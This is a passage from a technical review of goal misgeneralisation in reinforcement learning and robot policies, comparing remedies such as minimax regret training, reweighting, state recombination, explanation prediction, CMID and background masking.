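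The effect of breaking a correlation depends on the model as well as the training data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, each with its own camera angle, then tested each task with the other's camera angle. In these swapped trials, MiniVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅ attempted the task that matched the camera angle 99% to 100% of the time. SmolVLA, which is smaller than π₀ and π₀.₅, did so in 0% of trials, and a version of SmolVLA built on an older vision-language model did so in 45%.

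SmolVLA was not much better at the correct task, though. It succeeded in 10% of crossed trials, compared with 62% of trials with the familiar pairings. Its low shortcut rate alone makes it look more robust than it was, because it often failed the correct task without doing the wrong one instead.

On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues paired a green cup with one target and a purple cup with another. After the colours were swapped, SmolVLA never followed the cup's colour and succeeded in 77.5% of trials, while the version with the older component followed the colour in 17.5%. Both models relied more on the irrelevant features when a blue towel in the background also indicated the target in training. SmolVLA then followed the colour in 27.5% of trials and the other version in 100%.

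Gerigk and colleagues also blocked, one layer at a time, the connections that carry information from the image or the instruction to the units that produce movements. In the early layers, information from the image shifted the activity of these units towards the pattern associated with the wrong task. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction shifted it back in later layers. In models that followed the camera angle, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

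Training π₀ with a method that makes the image a less consistent guide to the task reduced its shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success on crossed pairings from 0% to 48%. The policy had stopped relying on the irrelevant feature but still encoded it, since linear probes could identify the task from the model's representation of the image.

### Whether reward is the cause

The robot experiments show that policies can learn shortcuts without reward. Policies trained on correct actions followed an irrelevant cue in nearly every crossed trial, at least as consistently as any of the reward-trained agents. Their training data contained only matched pairings, so the labelled actions could not distinguish the intended feature from the cue, just as reward cannot at ρ = 1. Different models trained on the same demonstrations followed the cue at rates from 0% to 100%, so the correlation in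 the data does not alone determine whether a model follows the cue.

Changing the reward can remove a shortcut, as the penalty for needless tool calls did. Langosco and colleagues kept the original reward in CoinRun and obtained a large improvement by moving the coin in a few levels. Both changes gave the agents experience they had lacked, in which the shortcut earned less than the intended behaviour. A designer can create this difference through either the reward function or the training environments.

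Reward may still make shortcuts more common or harder to unlearn. Once an agent that learns by trial and error follows the spurious feature, it rarely succeeds on the exceptions, and its own behaviour can create new correlations. The experiments with robots and reward-trained agents differ in their tasks, networks and previous training, so comparing them cannot show how large these effects are. A direct comparison, which none of these studies made, would train the same network on the same images at ρ = 0.95, once with reward and once with the correct actions, and then test both versions on mismatched images.

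## What separates features that reward leaves joined

When reward does not distinguish two features, the information needed to tell them apart has to come from somewhere else. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels gave agents experience in which the shortcut failed, and penalizing needless tool calls changed the reward. Researchers have also changed how much each experience counts, described the important feature in words, and built in assumptions about how features behave. The hardest case for all of these remedies is ρ = 1 in the object and background example, where the agent never sees A on blue or B on green.

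A remedy can also test an explanation of the failure, provided it changes only the part of training that the explanation blames.

### Training on the worst cases

The *regret* of a policy in some situation is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of situations minimises the average regret, so it tolerates a large regret in rare situations. Minimax regret training looks for the policy π with the smallest regret under whichever mix Λ is worst for it:

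min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ), where G(π; Λ) = max_π′ V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)

and V is the expected return. In practice an adversary, which is a program that selects training situations, searches for the mix with the highest regret while the agent learns.

In the object and background example, the simple policy's regret is 1 − σ(w_o + w_b) on matched images and 1 − σ(w_o − w_b) on mismatched ones. The adversary would show the agent whichever kind has the larger regret. The table gives calculated values for the three policies from the second section.

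| Weights (w_o, w_b) | Average regret at ρ = 0.95 | Regret on the adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| (2, 2) | 0.042 | 0.500 |
| (0, 4) | 0.066 | 0.982 |

If a regret below 0.1 is good enough, all three policies pass on average regret, but only the policy that ignores the background passes on the adversary's choice. At weights (0, 4), the adversary also reverses the direction of learning for the background's weight. The gradient of expected reward with respect to that weight is +0.016 when 5% of images are mismatched and −0.018 when all of them are.

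Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible on every mix of situations, including the one at test time. In their setting the policy observes the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze. The smallest maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every maze. When the agent sees only part of the maze, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that even the best policy cannot avoid.

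The definition uses regret instead of low return because an adversary looking for low returns could fill training with mazes where the mouse cannot reach the cheese. The agent would learn nothing from those mazes, and every policy has zero regret in them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained PPO agents in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary mazes, but 10 keys and 3 chests in exceptional ones. The share of exceptional mazes ranged from 0.001% to 10%. When that share stayed fixed during training, agents needed about 10% to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to make a large difference, so the share needed varies by environment.

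Two regret-based methods did better in most cases. Prioritised level replay stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored mazes. In the corner task, both methods produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of mazes were exceptional. ACCEL with exact regret values succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of exceptional mazes, down to one in 100,000.

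Computing exact values required an algorithm that solved each maze, which is rarely possible in a larger task. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever earned in a maze minus its recent average there. In the key task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training on a fixed mix. The exceptional mazes contain few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high return in them by luck, and the estimate stays too low.

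The running example has the same weakness. An agent that follows the background and explores in 10% of episodes succeeds on a mismatched image once in 20 attempts on average. Until its first success, its best return on that image is 0, so the estimated regret is 0, the same as for an image that is impossible to solve. After the first success, the estimate rises to about 0.95.

When the correlation is perfect (ρ = 1), replay has no exceptional mazes to store. The edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary maze into an exceptional one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the original mix contained no exceptional mazes. Minimax regret can therefore handle a perfect correlation if the generator can break it and the reward remains correct afterwards.

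These experiments are good evidence that rare exceptions cause goal misgeneralisation, because the methods changed which mazes the agents trained on without changing the network or the reward. The experiments measured only returns, so they do not show whether the agents' internal representations also changed.

### Giving exceptions more weight

An agent that has already encountered some exceptions can give them more weight instead of looking for new ones. Training on the advantage does this to some extent. A more direct method weights the stored images so that the features become independent.

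Reweighting works much better from the start of training than after the policy has come to rely on the background. At ρ = 0.95, a weight of 10 on each mismatched image and 0.526 on each matched one makes the two kinds count equally. For the simple policy, this turns the gradient of expected reward into the one for ρ = 0.5. If the policy starts from zero weights, the background's gradient is then exactly zero throughout training. But if the object's weight is 0 and the background's is already 4, a unit step leaves the background's weight at 4 and raises the object's by only 0.018.

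Weighting the images also makes learning noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 images with these weights are worth about 190 equally weighted ones, because the result depends so heavily on 50 of them. At ρ = 1, no weights can help, because there are no mismatched images to weight.

Huang, Sun and colleagues, in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation*, applied reweighting to agents that learn from images. The agents trained in several environments with different backgrounds or robot bodies. A classifier learned to identify an image's environment from its latent code, and the units that most influenced the classifier were likely to encode these differences. The algorithm then chose a weight for each image to reduce the dependence between these units and the others, and multiplied the image's contribution to the policy's loss by that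 weight.

This method's total return over five control tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds was 3,929, compared with 3,735 for the best alternative. With robot bodies outside the range seen in training, the totals were 2,253 and 1,858. Both tests introduced new values of a feature, so the results concern diversity shift more than correlation shift. In a more direct check of the mechanism, on a robot that picks up objects, the weights reduced the correlations between an object's mass and the other state variables. The effect was much weaker when Huang and colleagues tried to remove the correlations between all pairs of variables at once.

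The method also depends on the latent code it is meant to improve. If the encoder has suppressed the object, the algorithm cannot use that code to tell matched images from mismatched ones.

### Recombining states

Swapping parts of different states can create combinations that the agent has never met. Ding and colleagues use this to imitate a change in the hidden cause behind a correlation, such as the one between daylight and heavy traffic. Standard robust reinforcement learning methods prepare an agent for small random disturbances around the states it knows. Heavy traffic at night differs too much from light traffic at night to count as a small disturbance, and adding enough noise to cover it would also produce many impossible states.

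In Ding and colleagues' formal model, a hidden variable c affects the next state but not the reward directly. They define a policy's robust value as its lowest expected return over all distributions of c within a distance σ of the training distribution. They proved that when σ is greater than ½, there are tasks with T steps, each worth at most 1, in which the best policy under this definition beats the best policy under the standard definition by at least T/8. They constructed these tasks to be hard for the standard approach, so the proof does not show how common such tasks are.

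The hidden variable is unobserved, so their algorithm approximates a change in it. For a state s, it picks one variable i at random and replaces its value with that of another stored state s′, chosen to maximise

(sᵢ − s′ᵢ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sⱼ − s′ⱼ)².

The chosen state differs as much as possible in variable i and as little as possible in everything else. For example, a state with light traffic at night could receive the traffic value of a busy afternoon. A learned model then predicts the reward and the next state for the new combination, with a sparsity penalty that favors predictions that use few inputs. Soft actor-critic trains on a mixture of real and generated experience.

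Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which the correlation between two variables changed at test time. In four of the tasks only one of the variables mattered, and in the other four both did. The table gives test returns on a scale where 1 is soft actor-critic's return before the change.

| Task | Second variable | Soft actor-critic | Best of six other methods | Recombined states |
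|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Irrelevant | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Irrelevant | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Behavior | Relevant | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Relevant | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Relevant | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Door | Relevant | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

Recombination raised the average from 0.40 to 0.91 with little loss of performance in the original environments, where returns ranged from 0.92 to 1.06. The two methods that added random noise to states often did worse at test time than plain soft actor-critic.

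Adding a sparsity penalty to soft actor-critic's own networks helped when one variable was irrelevant but not when both mattered, so sparsity alone does not explain the results. In the Behavior task, the full method scored 1.02, compared with 0.66 without the swaps and 0.41 when the swapped states kept their old rewards and next states. The new combinations therefore help only if the agent also learns what would happen in them. Performance was good when 20% to 70% of the data were modified, but above 80% it fell in both the original and the changed environments.

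At ρ = 1, recombination can produce both missing images by swapping the backgrounds of A on green and B on blue, but it does not establish which action earns the reward on them. A reward model fitted to matched images can predict every reward from either the object or the background, and a sparsity penalty does not favor one over the other. If the model relies on the background, training on its rewards for the generated images also reinforces the background rule. In a longer task, the next state may help distinguish the two features, because the positions of nearby cars predict their next positions and brightness does not.

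The experiments used short lists of state variables, with traffic and brightness already in separate entries. An agent that learns from images would first need an encoder that separates them, and whether it can learn one is in doubt. Ding and colleagues suggest using generative models with disentangled codes. They also note that a swap sometimes breaks a real causal link between two variables and produces an impossible state.

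### Naming the feature that matters

Words can distinguish features that earn the same reward. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022), agents earned a reward for choosing the odd one out among four objects. During training, the odd object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to identify it. At test time, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

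Agents trained on reward alone tended to choose by colour. Other agents also learned to predict short sentences about the objects and their own choices, and each agent's sentences mentioned only one kind of feature. These agents followed the feature they had learned to describe in more than 85% of test choices. The reward was the same for all the agents, and the sentences never told an agent how to act. Each condition had only three training runs, but the preference changed with the sentences for all three features.

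The agents received no sentences at test time. During training, an extra output of the network predicted the sentence, and its prediction errors trained the encoder and memory as well as the output itself. The encoder therefore gets a gradient for the named feature even on images where the policy already succeeds. Without it, gradient starvation would leave that feature undeveloped on those images. The result fits this explanation, though Lampinen and colleagues measured the agents' choices, not how strongly the network encoded each feature.

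The features were perfectly correlated only in that the odd object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. Its actual colour, shape and texture varied independently from one episode to the next. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this recombination allows the network to separate the features. An agent could see a red triangle in one episode and a red square in another, and so learn what "red" refers to. The agent learned from the images how to tell the features apart, and the sentences influenced which one it used.

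In the object and background example at ρ = 1, the images would not provide that help. The word "A" would accompany every green image and no blue one, so the network could predict it from the background alone. The agents in these experiments started with no knowledge of language. A model that had already learned the word from other images might do better, but it would be using information from outside the task.

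Another set of tasks shows why more information is not always enough. The odd object was unique in only one feature, which changed between episodes, and the objects matched in pairs on the other features. In a simple two-dimensional world, agents that learned to reconstruct their images but not to predict sentences mostly relied on position and colour, so they succeeded only when one of these was the relevant feature. Agents that predicted sentences chose correctly over 90% of the time, and still did well without the reconstruction task. Reconstructing an image requires far more detail than predicting a sentence, but the reconstruction loss gives no extra weight to shape when shape matters.

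The benefit also depended on the content of the sentences. Randomly chosen sentences did not help, and sentences that fitted the room but did not depend on the agent's behaviour helped less than those that did. Feeding the sentences to the network as input did not help either, perhaps because a network can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

Lampinen and colleagues also let some agents break correlations themselves. Each episode had four trials, and only one kind of feature determined the reward throughout. In each of the first three trials, the agent could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture, and then choose an object. In the last trial the wand no longer worked, and one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture. A correct choice earned 1 in the first three trials and 10 in the last. An agent that made an object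 unique in colour and then received no reward for choosing it could rule out colour.

The agent in the one-step example cannot make this intervention. If it had a wand that repainted the background, it could identify the core feature from reward even at ρ = 1. But agents trained on reward alone did not learn to experiment, even though the task allowed experiments and rewarded them. Agents did learn to experiment when they also predicted explanations, which in this version named the relevant kind of feature.

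### Why independent units are the wrong target

Many disentanglement methods train the units of the latent code to be statistically independent, which penalizes a separate code when the features are correlated. They usually measure dependence by the mutual information I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, which is zero only if the two are independent. At ρ = 0.95, the mutual information between the units of the separate code is 0.71 bits, out of a possible 1.

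Other codes have a lower penalty. The product ob is +1 on matched images and −1 on mismatched ones. It is independent of both the object and the background, because 5% of images are mismatched whichever object or background they show. The codes (o, ob) and (b, ob) therefore satisfy the loss perfectly. In (b, ob), no single unit encodes the object, and a policy that takes a weighted sum of the units cannot recover it.

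The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | C) measures how much information X and Y share when C is known. The table gives the calculated values in bits for the two units of each code.

| Latent code | No condition | Object known | Background known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (o, b) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed: (o + b, o − b) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Object and match: (o, ob) | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Background and match: (b, ob) | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

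Only the separate code has a value of zero under both conditions. Once the object is known, a unit that encodes only the object adds no information about the background, however strongly the two are correlated. Funke and colleagues used this idea in supervised learning, where labels supply the true features to condition on.

The tests in the table have two gaps. A code with a single unit passes every test because it has no other unit to share information with. The merged code and the code without the object both pass this way, so another part of the training has to make the network keep both features. The second gap is at ρ = 1, where knowing one feature reveals the other, so all the conditional values are zero for every code and can't distinguish between them.

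### Conditioning on the past

An agent that learns from reward has no labels for the true features. CMID, the auxiliary task of Dunion and colleagues, replaces them with the agent's own history. For unit n of the latent code, it tries to reduce

I(zₙ,ₜ ; z₋ₙ,ₜ | zₙ,ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

to zero, where z₋ₙ stands for all the other units and a is the action. If a unit encodes only the position of a cart, its previous value and the last action should be enough to predict its current value, and the cart's colour should add nothing.

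The choice of condition comes from a causal graph of the task, in which each feature depends on its own previous value and on the action. Two features may be correlated because of earlier events, and knowing the full history of one feature and of the actions blocks every such connection. Knowing only the actions is not enough, because the agent chose each action in response to both features, so learning the action can make independent features dependent. For example, if a robot brakes for either a red light or a pedestrian, and it braked when the light was green, we can infer that a pedestrian was there.

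The full history would be too large to use as a condition, so CMID keeps only the last step. It then estimates the information by comparing real codes with artificial ones:

1. For each image in a batch, the algorithm takes one unit's previous value and the previous action.
2. It finds the images in the batch for which these were most similar.
3. It keeps the unit's current value and replaces all the other units with those from one of these neighbours.
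4. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the real codes from the artificial ones, using cross-entropy.
5. The encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator cannot tell apart from the artificial ones.

The algorithm repeats this for every unit. Swapping between neighbours preserves the link between the unit and the rest of the code that is due to the past, but breaks any other link. If the discriminator cannot detect the swap, the other units contain no information about this one beyond what the past provides. The encoder also learns from reward, and a coefficient balances the two losses. On the cart task, a coefficient of 0.5 worked well, while smaller and larger values reduced training returns.

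CMID raised returns considerably when the pairing of build and colour changed, and some of Dunion and colleagues' comparisons show that conditioning contributed to this. On the cart task with the reversed correlation, a version that penalised mutual information without conditioning did worse than CMID in training and at test time. A version that used the true features as labels also did worse on both, which Dunion and colleagues attribute to the extra classifiers it had to train. Conditioning on two or three past steps slowed learning. The search for neighbours and the additional updates increased run time by 67% on average.

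Whether the loss separates build from colour is less clear, because both stay the same throughout an episode. If a unit encodes only features that never change, its previous value already determines its current one, and nothing else can add information. The loss is then zero for the separate, mixed and merged codes alike. This follows from the formula for an encoder without noise, but would be only approximately true if the images were altered at random, as they are in SVEA.

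CMID can act more directly on features that move. If a unit mixed the pole's angle with the cart's position, it would share information with any other unit that tracked the cart, and the loss would push the encoder to separate the two features. The cart's build affects how its pole looks and moves, so a cleaner representation of the pole may help the policy recognise the build without using colour. This would explain the better returns, including those in training, but nobody appears to have tested it.

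The method cannot separate build from colour at ρ = 1, because the encoder's training data contains each build in only one colour. Moving features with a perfect correlation cause a different problem. In Pong, if the opponent's paddle always stays level with the ball, the paddle's current height reveals the ball's latest movement, which the ball's previous height does not. The loss would then penalise a code for keeping both the paddle and the ball, and could lead the encoder to stop encoding the ball.

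Dunion and colleagues note that CMID has to process each frame separately, because a stack of frames contains both position and velocity, and velocity directly affects position. They tested only colour as the irrelevant feature, and expect that moving backgrounds may require a longer history.

### Removing the background

A designer who knows in advance that the background is irrelevant can delete it. Blüml and colleagues use an object detector to draw a box around each object, then black out everything else before the image reaches the agent. In the object and background example, this works even at ρ = 1, because only the object is left to predict the reward. The designer supplies the missing information by assuming that only objects matter.

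The assumption does not help when the spurious feature belongs to an object. A mask that preserves an object's appearance would leave the colour of the cart in the image. Drawing every object as a white box would remove the colour, but could also remove useful information, such as the colours of the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. In that game, agents scored 3,174 with the full greyscale image, 4,833 with white boxes and 5,880 with the objects' normal appearance, so losing the information seems to have mattered less than simplifying the image.

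Masks also leave correlations between objects intact, so the masked agents' better scores against Pong's lazy opponent suggest that masking changed which object was easier for the network to use. This supports the role of salience. Blüml and colleagues found that masking did not protect agents in some other games. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, masked agents' scores fell sharply when the cars behaved differently.

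### Sorting the code by action and reward

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) is designed to sort the contents of an image instead of removing part of them. It starts from a world model, a network that predicts future images from past images and actions, which an agent can use to compare plans before acting. The model's encoder learned to reconstruct images without any information about rewards. CausalDreamer leaves this encoder unchanged and converts its output into four groups of units, based on whether the agent's actions affect what the units represent and whether it is relevant to reward. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as input, and a reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input. The four groups together must reproduce the encoder's output.

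Jha and colleagues tested the sorting by rendering the same episodes with two different backgrounds and measuring where the code changed. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change was in the groups meant to be irrelevant to reward, compared with 44% and 46% in equally large parts of the original code. This is more direct evidence of separation than a change in return, although about a quarter of the change was still in the reward-relevant groups.

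The effect on planning was modest. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, compared with 0.175 for the original model. Extra training without the four groups gave 0.167, so longer training does not explain the gain. On six altered versions of the tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.307 and the original model averaged 0.246. CausalDreamer did better with a new background or object but worse with all three new maze layouts, and neither model was much better than random in new environments. The study did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

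The two tasks with new backgrounds are weak evidence that sorting prevents failures. When the background changed, the original model's score fell from 0.120 to 0.088 on one task and rose from 0.067 to 0.087 on the other, so the change did it little harm. Both tasks also used unfamiliar backgrounds rather than familiar ones in new pairings.

A reversed correlation would be a harder test. The training loss encourages the reward-relevant groups to encode information about reward, but as Jha and colleagues acknowledge, it does not penalise encoding that information elsewhere. At ρ = 1, the background predicts the reward as well as the object does, so the reward-relevant groups could encode either one. In the one-step example, sorting by controllability would not separate them, because the agent's action changes neither.
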